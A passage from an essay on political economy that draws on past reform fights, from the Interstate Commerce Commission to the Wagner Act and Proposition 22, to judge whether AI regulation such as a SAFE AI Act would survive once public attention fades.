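Proposition 22 doesn't fit as well, because voters heard about it for months and the better-funded side still won. Voters may have had weaker views on it. Most Californians had no settled opinion on whether a driver should be an employee, so the companies could supply one, whereas PG&E was already unpopular with many of its customers. Most Americans already oppose having a data center nearby, but far fewer are likely to have a view on who should test an AI model, so advertisements should have more effect on opinions about testing. Public attention can also hurt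 a movement, as it did unions after the strikes of 1946.

In a 1972 article on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described what tends to happen after a victory. An alarming event makes people demand action, then they learn how much a solution would cost and turn to other issues. Organised companies remain involved after the public's attention has moved on. The Interstate Commerce Commission's first two decades fit this account well. But Downs also observed that agencies set up while attention is high usually outlast it, and the commission gained real powers when railroad rates became a national issue again under Theodore Roosevelt.

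A law may be more likely to survive after public attention fades if it creates groups that will defend it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared what happened to American reforms after they passed. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but Congress gradually opened new ones. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because it created new airlines that would have fought any return to the old rules. The Wagner Act similarly produced unions with millions of members and a steady income from dues. They could not prevent Taft-Hartley, but employers have never managed to repeal the rest of the Wagner Act.

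By that standard, one weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. This would give companies time to seek changes after many voters had stopped following the subject. But the delay would also give a new regulator time to hire people who understand the models, so removing it might only produce bad rules sooner.

Unions are the obvious group to defend laws on job displacement if those laws give them a role, as California's law on drivers does. Laws against concentrated power have no equally obvious defender. In the campaign against Standard Oil, independent oil producers did much of that work because the company's freight deals were costing them money every month. Small AI developers could do the same, although many rent their computers from the companies they would be complaining about.
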